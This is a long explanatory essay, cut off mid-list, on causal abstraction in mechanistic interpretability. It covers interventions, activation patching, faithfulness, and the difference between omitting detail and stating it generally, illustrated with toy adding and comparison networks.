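# Abstraction and Generality in Causal-Abstraction Explanations of Neural Networks

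## How can a neural network be explained by a simpler causal model?

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated system. Researchers have used it to study weather patterns, human brains and artificial neural networks. Its use on neural networks is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a network's internal parts produce its outputs. Such explanations leave out most of the network and describe the rest in coarser terms than the network's own numbers. Causal abstraction makes both simplifications at once, so they are easy to confuse. It is an open question whether an explanation that leaves out nearly all of a network can still be faithful to it.

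### Networks as causal models

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, which is learned in training and fixed afterwards. It then adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The function's output is the neuron's activation, which depends on the input. Running an input through all the layers in order is called a forward pass.

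That description is already most of a causal model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a function that computes its value from the values of the others. A solution is an assignment of values to all the variables that satisfies every function. A network can be written in this form by treating each neuron as a variable that ranges over the real numbers, with its weighted sum and ReLU as its function. No neuron in an ordinary layered network depends on itself, directly or indirectly, so each input has exactly one solution, which is the list of activations from the forward pass. No information about the network is lost, because the functions include its weights.

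Unlike a set of equations alone, a causal model determines what would happen if someone changed a variable's value. Even giving the network an input counts as such a change, because it overwrites the default values of the input variables.

### Intervening on a model

The Stanford AI Lab has published an example small enough to work through by hand. Imagine a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, and always gets the right answer. Between the inputs and the output it has a single layer of three neurons, L1, L2 and L3. Somebody proposes that the network works in two stages, adding x and y into a partial sum P, holding z aside as W, and then adding the two to get the total T. As a causal model the proposal has three variables besides the inputs:

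P = x + y,  W = z,  T = P + W.

On the input (1, 3, 5) the solution is P = 4, W = 5, T = 9.

A hard intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its function with a constant. One then solves the model again, leaving all the other functions unchanged. Setting P to 100 on the input above changes T to 105 and leaves W at 5. The chosen value can be anything in the variable's range, including one that the model would never produce for the inputs of interest.

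An interchange intervention is a hard intervention that borrows its value from a run on a different input. On the source input (4, 5, 6), P comes to 9. Go back to the base input (1, 3, 5), force P to be 9, and T comes out as 9 + 5 = 14, which is the answer to neither sum. In symbols, for a model $\mathcal{M}$, a source input $s$ and a target variable $X$, the intervention is

$$X \leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}_X(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{M}_s)),$$

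where $\mathcal{M}_s$ is the model with $s$ as its input, Solve gives the solution, and $\mathrm{Proj}_X$ picks out the value of $X$. Much of the literature calls this activation patching, and Geiger and colleagues propose to treat the two terms as synonyms, although some researchers use "patching" for other operations as well.

Experimenters borrow the value from another run because they don't know in advance what number in neuron L3 would stand for "the partial sum is 9"; the network might store the sum doubled or with its sign reversed. They can run the network on (4, 5, 6), copy whatever L3 then holds, and paste it into L3 during the run on (1, 3, 5). If the network now outputs 14, that is some evidence that L3 plays the role of P. If the network and the proposed model agree in this way on all inputs, the match between L3 and P holds.

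Ablation is a cruder method that destroys the information a component carries to see how the network's output suffers. The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers infer what a brain region does from the abilities an animal or patient loses when it is damaged. Some experimenters set the component to zero, which in the example gives P = 0 and T = 5. Others use its average over a set of inputs (for the two inputs above, P = 6.5 and T = 11.5), add random noise, or substitute its value from another input drawn at random. This last method is mechanically the same as an interchange intervention, but experimenters use the result differently. With an interchange intervention they check for a particular new answer, here 14, whereas with an ablation they usually measure how much the output has deteriorated. Ablation can therefore show that a network uses some piece of information but, as Geiger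 and colleagues point out, not how the network uses it.

### Why want a simpler model at all?

The two-stage account of addition is a high-level model, and the network described neuron by neuron is the low-level model. The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network when interventions on the low-level model have the effects that the high-level model predicts. The formal definition adds conditions on how the two models' variables correspond.

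The low-level model of a neural network is complete and exact, unlike the models biologists have of the systems they study, but it does not explain the network in simpler terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress how unusual this position is: researchers have the weights and the architecture, can compute the output for any input, and can alter any activation precisely, yet they still do not understand the system. The full trace of the computation on a given input is always available, but it is nearly worthless as an explanation because it is as long as the computation itself and contains none of the concepts that the network may have learned. This is so even though the trace amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output for that input.

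Even small networks can be hard to understand from their weights. One standard test problem in this literature presents two pairs of shapes and asks whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious method is to check each pair and then compare the two results. Geiger and colleagues describe a network of 34 neurons for the task, and report that when such a network learns the task by training, looking at its weights gives no insight into whether it uses that method. The questions people ask about deployed systems are even further removed from the weights. The Stanford AI Lab lists whether a model is robust to certain kinds of input, whether it treats all groups fairly and whether it is safe to deploy, and nobody answers these questions by reading the weights.

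In the study of minds, much of the interest lies at a level between brain chemistry and observable behaviour, in the procedure by which a person gets from a question to an answer. High-level models of neural networks are meant to describe that middle level, so they have to leave out detail. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, observe that a complete explanation of a complex causal system would be burdensome and counterproductive, and that people ordinarily cope by citing only the causes closest to an event. Researchers who can intervene anywhere in a network need not rely on that habit, and causal abstraction gives them another way to condense an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also tie understanding to compression, but they caution that a zip file is compressed too and does not obviously help anyone understand its contents.

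### Two senses of faithfulness

A short, readable model may not describe what the network actually computes. An explanation that does is usually called faithful, but the literature has used the term loosely. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), most authors either define faithfulness informally, as reflecting the network's actual reasoning, or equate it with the result of a particular test. The paper's own definition applies to scores for how much each part of an input or network matters. The scores must predict the effects of interventions, and the interventions must put the network only into states its training prepared it for.

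Some researchers call an explanation faithful when it matches the network's outputs. LIME, a popular method from 2016, fits a simple model to a complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input and measures faithfulness by how closely their outputs agree there. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies a related standard to the explanations that language models give of their own answers, under which a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will respond to related inputs. This may be enough for someone who only needs to anticipate a system's behaviour. Its limitation is that it doesn't take into account how the network produces its outputs. LIME gives the same explanation for any two networks that behave identically, even if they work differently inside, although its inventors presented this as an advantage.

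Others mean that the explanation matches how the network reaches its outputs. The adding network can match an explanation's outputs without matching it in this sense. Suppose that L3 holds x alone, that L1 holds y + z, and that the output adds the two. This network adds perfectly, so the two-stage model above agrees with it on every input. But copying L3's value from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 3, 5) gives 4 + 8 = 12, while the two-stage model, with L3 in the role of P, predicts 14. No neuron in this network holds x + y, and checking its sums could not have revealed that. The Stanford AI Lab reports that models outside toy cases can also have perfect accuracy on a task and still fail some of the interchange interventions that a high-level model of the task allows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, draws roughly the same distinction between behavioural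 interpretability, which looks at input–output pairs, and mechanistic interpretability, which looks at activations and parameters.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the two senses separate names. Behavioural faithfulness is agreement in outputs. An explanation E has explanatory faithfulness to a model M, over a distribution D of inputs, to the extent that the activations E gives for each layer closely match M's on inputs from D. Faithfulness defined this way comes in degrees and depends on the set of inputs. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) adopts the distinction and states both points explicitly.

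A separate question is whether anyone can establish explanatory faithfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that each network has a unique ideal explanation in terms of the structures it has learned, and they adapt an argument for scientific realism to show that researchers can get near it. They argue that if an explanation predicts the relevant information in the activations layer by layer, and interventions confirm that the network uses what those activations represent, it would be close to miraculous for the explanation to be badly wrong. Their example of a good explanation is a 2023 account by Neel Nanda and colleagues of how a network does modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps round, like hours on a clock). They admit that some other explanations noticeably change a model's performance when researchers substitute them for part of its computation. Their argument also depends on how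 strict the tests are, and they acknowledge that the significance levels used in practice may be much too lenient.

The definition also has the awkward consequence that the full trace of a computation satisfies it perfectly, since the trace gives every activation at every layer, even though explanation was supposed to improve on the trace. The two-stage model of addition, meanwhile, gives no value for neuron L2. On a strict reading, "each layer" includes L2, so any explanation that omits a neuron falls short. On a lenient reading, the comparison covers only the activations that the explanation includes, so the less an explanation includes, the easier it is to pass off as faithful.

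### The part nobody mentions

Whether an explanation can leave out L2 depends on what L2 does. If its connection to the output has a weight of zero, leaving it out makes no difference. But L1 and L2 might each hold half of z. Copying L3 across would still change the output to 9 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 14, so a researcher who tested only the partial sum would see the expected result and not discover that L2 held half of z. L2 might also stay at zero until x exceeds 1,000 and then add the excess to the output. Every experiment with small numbers would then confirm the two-stage model, but on x = 1,200 the network's output would be 200 too high.

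Explanations of real language models have similar gaps. Given the text "ABABA", a language model can predict "B" with the help of induction heads, components that look for an earlier "A" and work with others that attend to whatever followed it. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this describes one component in the causal pathway, but not how the model recognises the repeating pattern or how it gets from attending to the earlier "B" to producing another one. Some researchers want to reserve the word "mechanistic" for explanations that cover every step from input to output, but the field has not widely adopted that standard.

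Geiger and colleagues allow some low-level variables to be "forgotten", meaning that these variables correspond to nothing in the high-level model. In a version of the shape-matching network that they built by hand, 16 of the 34 neurons are forgotten. In a language model with millions or billions of parameters, an explanation that names a handful of variables leaves out almost everything. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that this can be serious where safety is at stake, because an explanation of a model's average behaviour may miss an internal pathway that becomes active only on adversarial or unusual prompts. When a researcher names only three or four variables, it is therefore fair to ask whether they are claiming that the rest of the network makes no difference to the behaviour, that it made none on the inputs tested, or nothing about the rest at all.

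## How does leaving something out differ from stating it generally?

The report that neuron L3 of the adding network holds the partial sum of x and y simplifies the network in two ways. It leaves out L2, which is abstraction in the sense of omission. It also describes L3 with some generality, because the statement is true of more cases than a precise one would be. For example, it would be just as true if L3 stored the sum in some other form.

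Philosophers of science often use the word "abstraction" both for leaving something out and for stating it generally. *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* (Levy and Bechtel, 2013) defines abstraction as "the omission of detail", but also counts giving a range instead of a value as abstraction. Levy later proposed that one representation is more abstract than another if it is less informative about the same target. *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing* (Stuart and Kozlov, 2024) explains that, on this proposal, "mammal" is more abstract than "red-tailed chipmunk". But a zoologist who writes "mammal" states the kind of animal generally, while one who records only the animal's weight leaves its kind out. Both give less information than they could, and a scale of informativeness doesn't distinguish between these two ways of doing so.

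Michael Strevens's theory of causal explanation, presented in *Depth* (2008), sets two conditions for one model to be an abstraction of another. Every causal influence in the more abstract model must also appear in the less abstract one, and the less abstract model must entail everything that the more abstract one states. Under this definition, a modeller can produce an abstraction by dropping influences, by describing the same influences more loosely, or by doing both.

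Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) warn in *Thinking about Mechanisms* against confusing degrees of abstraction with degrees of "generality or scope". They use "abstraction" to mean how much detail a description includes, and one of their examples of removing detail is replacing a particular DNA sequence with "any DNA sequence". They use "generality" to mean the range of cases the description covers. Their warning therefore separates scope from both omitting something and stating it loosely, but it does not separate those two from each other.

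### One explanation in four versions

An example from Clarke, in *The Explanatory Virtue of Abstracting Away from Idiosyncratic and Messy Detail*, shows how the two choices combine. Eve has taken mescaline and hallucinated. The dose that makes a mammal hallucinate depends on its species, its sex and its body mass. Eve weighs 70 kg, and for a woman of that weight the threshold, in Clarke's made-up figures, is 1,000 mg. She took 2,500 mg. Someone explaining what happened to her can mention several aspects of the case or only the dose, and can give the figures exactly or loosely:

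| | Stated precisely | Stated generally |
|---|---|---|
| **Several aspects** | Eve is a woman, weighs 70 kg and took 2,500 mg of mescaline. | Eve is a woman, weighs no more than 70 kg and took over 1,000 mg of mescaline. |
| **One aspect** | Eve took 2,500 mg of mescaline. | Eve took over 1,000 mg of mescaline. |

All four statements are true. Moving down the table or to the right makes the statement true of more people, so the two moves are easy to confuse, but they add different people. The top-right statement covers a 60 kg woman who took 1,500 mg but not a 90 kg man who took 2,500 mg, and the bottom-left statement covers the man but not the woman.

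The versions also help answer different questions. A reader told that Eve took "over 1,000 mg" can infer that 1,200 mg would also have been enough, but not whether it would still have been enough if she had been twice as heavy, because the explanation leaves out her weight.

In Clarke's terms, leaving something out and stating it generally both make an explanation logically more modest, meaning that the old statement entails the new one but not the reverse. He defends them with quite different arguments. For leaving things out, he imagines someone who says that Eve hallucinated because she took over 1,000 mg of mescaline and is a lawyer. Both facts are true, but mentioning her profession falsely suggests that it contributed to the hallucination, and leaving it out removes that suggestion.

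To argue for generality, Clarke compares "exactly 2,500 mg" with "over 1,000 mg". From the exact figure, the listener learns only that 2,500 mg of mescaline would make Eve hallucinate and that none at all would not. From the looser one, the listener learns what would happen at any dose above or below the threshold, and so learns more about other circumstances even though the speaker has literally asserted less. This argument is separate from the one for leaving out Eve's profession, because her exact dose carries no false suggestion that would justify rounding it, and omitting her profession doesn't tell the listener what would happen at other doses.

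A summary usually states details generally, even though it can look as if it leaves them out. Clarke describes two epidemiologists who want to explain why over a million people in a society carried herpes in 1990. One traces the chain of infections that led to each carrier. The other starts from the previous year's total of over 900,000 carriers and uses an equation for how the virus spreads in a society with that society's pattern of relationships. The second epidemiologist names nobody, but every carrier counts towards the total. In the same way, a high-level variable that summarises five hundred neurons is a general statement about all of them. An explanation omits only the neurons that contribute to none of its variables.

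A statement can also become simpler without becoming more general or leaving anything out. When a flame heats a chamber of gas that pushes a piston, the energy inside the chamber rises if

$$(\sqrt{Q}+\sqrt{W})(\sqrt{Q}-\sqrt{W})>0,$$

where $Q$ is the heat supplied and $W$ is the work done on the piston. Multiplying out the brackets gives $Q > W$. The two conditions are equivalent, but most people can see at a glance what follows from the second. Clarke counts this ease of understanding as a variety of abstractness in its own right and argues that it is independent of the others. Someone who finds a neater formula for what a neuron computes may have helped their readers a great deal without omitting or generalising anything.

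### Scope and idealization

The scope of an account is the set of cases its author claims it covers. For an explanation of a neural network, these may be inputs or other networks. A looser statement is true of more cases, so an author can often claim a wider scope for it, but precision and scope can also vary separately. Hooke's law gives the force a spring exerts as exactly $F=-kX$, where $X$ is how far the spring has been stretched and $k$ is its stiffness, but the law fails when the spring is stretched too far. Newton's law of gravitation is just as exact and holds over a much wider range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* uses the two laws to illustrate invariance, the range of interventions over which a causal generalization holds.

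Machamer, Darden and Craver make a similar point about scope with an example from biology. They consider two schemas equally abstract, although "DNA makes RNA, and RNA makes protein" covers most protein synthesis in most species and "RNA makes protein" covers only some viruses.

Clarke objects that "scope" is ambiguous. A generalization about mescaline can apply to more or fewer individuals (all mammals, or only humans) and to more or fewer changes in each individual (any dose, or only doses between 5,000 and 5,001 mg and between 0 and 1 mg). With neural networks, the individuals are the networks, and the changes are the inputs and interventions a researcher might try.

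Evidence for one kind of breadth isn't always evidence for the other. Clarke imagines a region of the Himalayas whose inhabitants would all give to charity if they received a million dollars. It doesn't follow that existing millionaires would give to charity if they moved there. For much the same reason, testing one trained network on every possible input would not show how a second network works, even if the two behave identically.

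Idealization differs from both omission and generalization because it involves saying something false. Martin Thomson-Jones wrote in 2005 that idealization "requires the assertion of a falsehood", whereas abstraction "involves the omission of a truth". Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguished the two slightly differently in 2009, saying that an abstract description leaves a lot out, while an idealized one describes an imaginary system that would be concrete if it were real. According to Stuart and Kozlov, this way of distinguishing them still dominates the philosophy of science.

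Calculating a pendulum's swing without mentioning air resistance is abstraction, while stating that there is no air is idealization. Researchers also idealize when they study a small part of a network by replacing all other activations with averages, because they describe the network as if it ran in a state it may never reach by itself.

Scientists routinely idealize, so a false statement does not automatically spoil an explanation. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, uses this point to defend explanations of AI models against the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Rudin argued in 2019 that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong" and that people should stop using such models for high-stakes decisions. Sullivan replies that science has not historically demanded strict fidelity to the truth.

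Clarke accepts a falsehood only if it becomes true once one adds the proviso that all other causes have been neutralised. "Oppositely charged objects move closer together" passes this test, but the suggestion that Eve would not have hallucinated if she had not been a lawyer does not. Strevens requires the falsehood to concern something that makes no difference to what is being explained. Readers can learn from such an idealization what they can safely ignore. But to meet Strevens's condition, an author must know what makes no difference, and with a large network that is usually one of the things researchers are trying to find out.

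The contrast can also make omission look more harmless than it is. In *Abstraction as Strategy*, Sánchez-Dorado suspects that some philosophers keep the contrast for that reason, because if abstraction merely leaves out truths, only idealization can misrepresent. But people can draw false conclusions from a true statement because of what it leaves out. A doctor who learned only that Eve hallucinated because she took over 1,000 mg might assume that 1,000 mg is the threshold for everybody.

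### Is omission only extreme generality?

One objection to the distinction is that omission is just the extreme case of generality. We can describe Eve's weight more and more generally by saying that she weighs 70 kg, between 60 and 80 kg, between 10 and 1,000 kg, or simply something. The last description is true of everyone. In a causal model, it corresponds to merging all possible weights into a single value. A variable with only one possible value carries no information, so leaving it out loses nothing.

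For plain descriptions the objection is correct. "Eve took over 1,000 mg and weighs something" gives no more information than "Eve took over 1,000 mg". But an explanation also has implications for what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold rises in proportion to body mass. If Eve had weighed 210 kg, she would have needed 3,000 mg, and her 2,500 mg would not have been enough. Someone who explains her hallucination without mentioning her weight has given an incomplete explanation, but need not have claimed anything about this case. Someone who merges all weights into one value, and stands by the result, has falsely claimed that weight makes no difference, which implies that Eve would have hallucinated at 210 kg as well.

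The same distinction applies to conditionals. *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, a paper in the British Journal for the Philosophy of Science, divides an explanation into the facts of the case and a conditional that links them to the event. In one of its examples, a conductor is annoyed because Bob coughed, although a cough from anyone would have annoyed him. Dropping Bob from the facts gives the weaker claim "someone coughed", which leaves open who did. Dropping him from the conditional produces "if someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed". This is a stronger claim because it covers everyone else in the hall, and so implies that it doesn't matter who coughed.

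Interventionist theories, which define causes by what happens when someone changes them, give another reason to treat the limit of a single value as a special case. They require every variable in a causal claim to have at least two possible values, since C causes E only if some change in C would change E or its probability. A variable that distinguishes only "up to 70 kg" from "over 70 kg" is crude, but an experimenter can move a subject from one value to the other and see whether the outcome changes as predicted. A variable with only one value can't be changed, so it can't cause anything in the model.

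The objection is partly right, because a model without a weight variable and a model whose weight variable has a single value can make the same predictions from the same dose. They differ only in whether their authors claim that those predictions still hold when the weight changes. Readers cannot tell this from the equations alone, so authors have to say which they mean, unless the formal definition they use already determines it, as definitions of causal abstraction may.

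In the version of the adding network where L1 and L2 each hold half of z, L3 holds x + y regardless of what L2 holds. But it is false that the output is the sum of the three inputs whatever L2 holds, since setting L2 to 100 on the input (1, 3, 5) changes the output from 9 to 106.5. No such experiment can refute a researcher who has said nothing about L2, but nobody can use that researcher's account to predict what happens when L2 changes.

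In practice, people seldom treat an omission as neutral. Clarke's examples depend on listeners inferring more than a speaker literally says, and a reader who sees three components in a diagram may conclude that the others don't matter. A more careful way to leave something out is to presuppose that it does its job. Strevens calls this "frameworking": scientists treat part of the causal story as a black box and explain the rest on the assumption that the box works. For the adding network, one could say that L3 supplies x + y to the output, provided that the rest of the network supplies z. This leaves open how L2 works but specifies what the explanation requires from it, and other researchers can check whether that condition holds.

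### How much detail does an explanation need?

The case for more detail comes mainly from the new mechanists, philosophers who hold that many sciences, above all biology, explain things by finding the mechanisms behind them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* identifies *Thinking about Mechanisms* as the paper that came to represent the movement. Franklin-Hall's *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (2016) summarises the mechanists' theory as the view that an explanation uses a largely truthful model of the system responsible for a phenomenon to convey how that system works.

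Machamer, Darden and Craver add that a complete description has no gaps that leave particular steps unintelligible. They illustrate this with a neuron that goes from its resting state of about −70 millivolts to a peak of about +50:

1. A spreading electrical change repels the positive charges in a corkscrew-shaped part of a protein in the cell membrane.
2. The corkscrew rotates and opens a channel through the membrane.
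3. Other parts of the protein move into the channel, and their pattern of charges lets only sodium through.
4. Positively charged sodium ions flow into the cell.

Writing only that the electrical change "activates" the channel names a step without explaining it. Carl Craver warned in 2007 that such filler terms can "give the illusion that the explanation is complete when it is not". Explanations of neural networks are open to the same criticism, because saying that a language model "recognises" a repeated pattern only names the step that needs explaining.

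Even so, the mechanists do not require a description to include every detail. Machamer, Darden and Craver accept that textbook descriptions leave out many background conditions, such as acidity and available energy. They also say that each field stops at the parts it regards as unproblematic. Neurobiologists stop at molecules and ions, and rarely have reason to go down to quantum physics. A physicist would therefore find many gaps in a description that a neurobiologist considers complete.

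Examples alone do not settle how much detail is best. "Socrates died because he drank hemlock" seems a better explanation than "he drank poison", and "a crack in the keystone brought the building down" is more helpful than "the building was structurally unsound". But a square peg with one-inch sides fails to go through a round hole one inch across because its diagonal is about 1.41 inches, and listing the position of every molecule in the peg would only make that reason harder to see.

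*Should Explanations Omit the Details?* tries to reconcile such cases by arguing that more information is always better, and that people overlook where the information comes from. On this view, the facts of the case should be as detailed as possible, and the conditional should have as few conditions as possible. The best explanation of the conductor's mood is then that Bob coughed, and that the conductor is annoyed if anyone coughs.

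This advice works better for the conditional than for the facts. Applied to a neural network, it would favour listing every activation on the given input, which is the full trace that Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider nearly worthless as an explanation. But the paper does identify a kind of generality worth avoiding. "Substances in the cyano group cause death" is a stronger claim than "cyanide causes death" because it covers more chemicals, while "poisons cause death" is weaker because being harmful is part of what it means to be a poison. A researcher makes the same mistake by defining a component by its effect on the output and then citing the component to explain that effect.

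Strevens also leaves details out of the facts. On his account, a good explanation is the least detailed causal story that still guarantees the event, or at least makes it highly probable. The exact path of each splinter is irrelevant to why a window broke, because it affects how the window broke and not whether it did. With a network, the right amount of detail would likewise depend on what needs explaining. An account of why a language model ranked one word above all others can ignore small differences in probability that an account of the exact probabilities would have to include.

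Strevens also limits how general an explanation may become. The explanation that a window broke because "it was hit by a rock or a sonic boom" is more general than one that names either cause alone, and it still guarantees that the window breaks. He rules it out because it lacks cohesion, which requires the processes that an explanation groups together to be close neighbours in terms of fundamental physics. According to the review of *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the best abstraction on his account balances generality, cohesion and accuracy.

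Angela Potochnik objects that scientists don't work like this. Ecologists use the same pair of Lotka–Volterra equations to model how populations of very different predators and prey rise and fall, and they seem untroubled by the physical differences between the species. Still, if a network added small numbers in L3 and looked up large ones in a memorised table, "it uses L3 or the table" would be a poor explanation of its ability to add, and Strevens's requirement explains why.

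Levy and Bechtel object to the demand for detail for a different reason. Mechanists agree that a mechanism's organization matters, but they have tended to stress the specifics of its parts. Levy and Bechtel argue that in some cases the explanation lies in how the parts are connected. Their examples are network motifs, small patterns of connections that recur in the networks through which genes regulate one another.

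In the coherent feedforward loop motif, gene X switches on gene Y, and X and Y together switch on gene Z. When a signal activates X, Y's protein takes time to build up. If the signal is brief, X switches off before there is enough of that protein, and Z never starts. If the signal lasts, Z starts after a delay and stops as soon as the signal ends, because Z needs X. The loop therefore filters out brief signals, and this explanation holds for any genes with the right connections and suitable timing.

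The explanation omits the chemistry of the three genes and states one quantity generally, requiring only that Y's protein take longer to build up than a brief signal lasts. But it can't leave out how X and Y act on Z. If either of them is enough to switch Z on, the delay comes when the signal ends instead of when it begins. In the bacterium E. coli, a loop of that kind prolongs the production of flagella, the threads the bacterium uses to swim. Two networks with the same wiring diagram can thus behave differently, which is a reason to be cautious when an explanation of a neural network is only a diagram of connected components.

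Some mechanists have answered that their view always allowed for abstraction. Boone and Piccinini (2016) argue in *Mechanistic Abstraction* that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation abstracts. Most phenomena scientists explain are general, such as how neurons fire rather than how one neuron fired on one occasion, so the explanation should include the components, causal powers and connections that produce the general phenomenon. It should leave out details peculiar to a single instance, even when those details are known.

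Craver and Kaplan (2020) reach a similar conclusion in *Are More Details Better?* They argue that, other things being equal, more details improve an explanation when they are relevant, but not otherwise. Which details are relevant depends on the contrast being explained, meaning why one thing happened rather than a particular alternative. An explanation is complete when it includes everything relevant to that contrast and nothing else.

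The two sides therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Strevens would drop whatever makes no difference, and Craver and Kaplan do not require an explanation to include it. But finding out what is relevant can be difficult even in a tiny network. In the version of the adding network where L2 does nothing until x exceeds 1,000, L2 is irrelevant to why the network answers 9 rather than 8 to (1, 3, 5), so a complete explanation omits it. Yet L2 alone explains why the network gets the sum wrong when x is 1,200. Someone who had studied only small inputs would have no way of knowing that their explanation was complete only for those inputs.

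Williams and colleagues (2025) apply a similar pluralism to neural networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. In their view, researchers can divide a network into parts in more than one way, and which division is most useful depends on what they want to explain. A critic therefore has to know what question an explanation answers before objecting that it leaves too much out, though this doesn't make all explanations equally good.

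*Evaluating Explanations*, a second 2025 paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, proposes judging explanations of networks by a list of virtues drawn from several schools in the philosophy of science. These include accuracy, simplicity and being hard to vary, which means that changing any part of the explanation would spoil it. Some of the virtues conflict, since adding components can make an explanation more accurate but less simple. Simplicity also needs a clearer definition, because an explanation can be simple in different ways. It can describe ten neurons exactly and omit the rest, or it can summarise a thousand neurons with a single loose variable that gives little detail about each. Any single measure of simplicity would have to weigh these against each other.

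## What does a causal abstraction omit, and what does it state generally?

In the mathematics of causal abstraction, omission and generality are separate, though a finished explanation usually contains both. To connect a high-level model to a network, a researcher must specify which neurons belong to each high-level variable and how to compute the variable's value from their activations. The explanation omits any neuron that belongs to no variable. It describes activations generally where many different ones give a variable the same value.

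### When do two models agree?

The basic definition comes from Rubenstein and colleagues, who introduced it in 2017 under the name "exact transformation". They wanted to know when two causal models with different variables can both be correct descriptions of one system. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a version with two maps. The first, $\tau$, translates a complete list of low-level values into a complete list of high-level values. The second, $\omega$, translates low-level interventions into high-level ones. The high-level model $\mathcal{H}$ is an exact transformation of the low-level model $\mathcal{L}$ if

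$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ translates. On the left, one intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, one translates the intervention first and then solves the high-level model. The two routes must lead to the same values.

In the simplest form of the adding network, L3 holds x + y, L1 holds z and L2 does nothing. Setting L3 to 9 on the input (1, 3, 5) gives the output 14, and $\tau$ translates the result as P = 9, W = 5, T = 14. Alternatively, we can translate the intervention first. $\omega$ turns "set L3 to 9" into "set P to 9", and making that change in the two-stage model gives the same three values.

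Both maps must be surjective, so every high-level value and intervention corresponds to at least one in the network. Both may also be partial, so they can leave some low-level values and interventions untranslated. The equation has to hold only for the interventions that $\omega$ translates, so no other experiment can count against the high-level model.

Rubenstein and colleagues required only that some suitable $\omega$ exist, while the later version tests a particular pair of maps. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Geiger, Ibeling, Zur and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the 2023 preprint *Causal Abstraction*, treats this difference as inessential. But what an abstraction omits depends a good deal on which interventions $\omega$ covers.

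### Assigning neurons to variables

An exact transformation doesn't have to match particular neurons with particular variables, since $\tau$ could compute each high-level value from the whole network. In 2019, Beckers and Halpern introduced a stricter relation called constructive abstraction. Each high-level variable $X$ gets its own group of low-level variables, $\Pi_X$, and no two groups overlap. An alignment map, $\pi_X$, turns the group's activations into a value of $X$. The remaining low-level variables form a leftover group, $\Pi_\bot$, which has no map.

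The groups and their maps determine $\tau$ and $\omega$. $\tau$ translates a state of the network by applying each map to its own group, and $\omega$ translates an intervention on a group in the same way. The high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network if it is an exact transformation under this $\tau$ and $\omega$. Beckers and Halpern give examples of exact transformations that are not constructive abstractions.

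Geiger and colleagues' journal version proves that every such alignment breaks down into three steps:

1. Marginalization removes the leftover variables and links whatever fed into them directly to whatever they fed.
2. Variable merge bundles each group into one variable, whose value is the list of its members' values.
3. Value merge treats several values of a variable as one.

The first step is omission and the third is generality. The second step loses no information about the activations, since the bundled value (3, 0) still records both. But it allows fewer interventions, because an experimenter must now set the whole group at once, and the high-level model does not predict what happens when only one member is changed.

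The paper illustrates the steps with a model that finds the larger of two positive numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its three middle variables are $Y_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, $Y_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$ and $Y_3=x_1+x_2$, and the output is half their sum. For 7 and 4, the middle variables are 3, 0 and 11, and the output is 7.

Omitting $Y_3$ does no harm, because the output can take $x_1+x_2$ straight from the inputs:

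$$Z=\tfrac{1}{2}(Y_1+Y_2+x_1+x_2).$$

Bundling $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ into the pair (3, 0) is harmless too. The last step replaces the pair with a yes or no that records whether the first number is at least as large as the second. The new output is $x_1$ if yes and $x_2$ if no.

The resulting model gives the right answer for every pair of numbers, but an interchange intervention shows that it isn't a constructive abstraction, although the paper presents it as one. On the input (5, 1), the pair is (4, 0), which also translates as yes. Copying (4, 0) into the run on (7, 4) changes the output of the more detailed model to ½(4 + 0 + 7 + 4) = 7.5. In the simplified model, the variable stays yes, so the prediction is still 7.

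Value merging is therefore safe only if the merged values have the same effects on everything else in the high-level model. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from Stephen Yablo that meets this condition, in which a pigeon is trained to peck at anything red. The pigeon pecks at crimson and scarlet alike, so "red" can safely stand for both. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson would wrongly suggest that it would not have pecked at scarlet.

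Merging can also fail when the high-level model makes a distinction that the network has lost. The pair $(Y_1, Y_2)$ is (3, 0) for both inputs (7, 4) and (5, 2), so no map can recover the first number from it. A high-level variable for "the first number" therefore cannot have this pair as its group.

Omitting variables requires no comparable condition. In a network without loops, one can always substitute the functions of the omitted neurons into the functions of the neurons that come after them. A researcher can even omit every variable between input and output, leaving a model that links the two directly. This model is exact, but it does not describe how the network gets its answers, and its function may be as complicated as the network. Omitting variables makes an explanation simpler only if the remaining functions are simple.

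### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard work through an example that needs both omission and generality. The task is the comparison of two pairs described earlier. Psychologists have used versions of it to test for abstract thought in children and other animals, and chimpanzees can solve it. The high-level model has four inputs, $A_1$ to $A_4$, each 0 or 1, and three further variables:

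- $B_1$ is 1 if $A_1=A_2$, and 0 otherwise.
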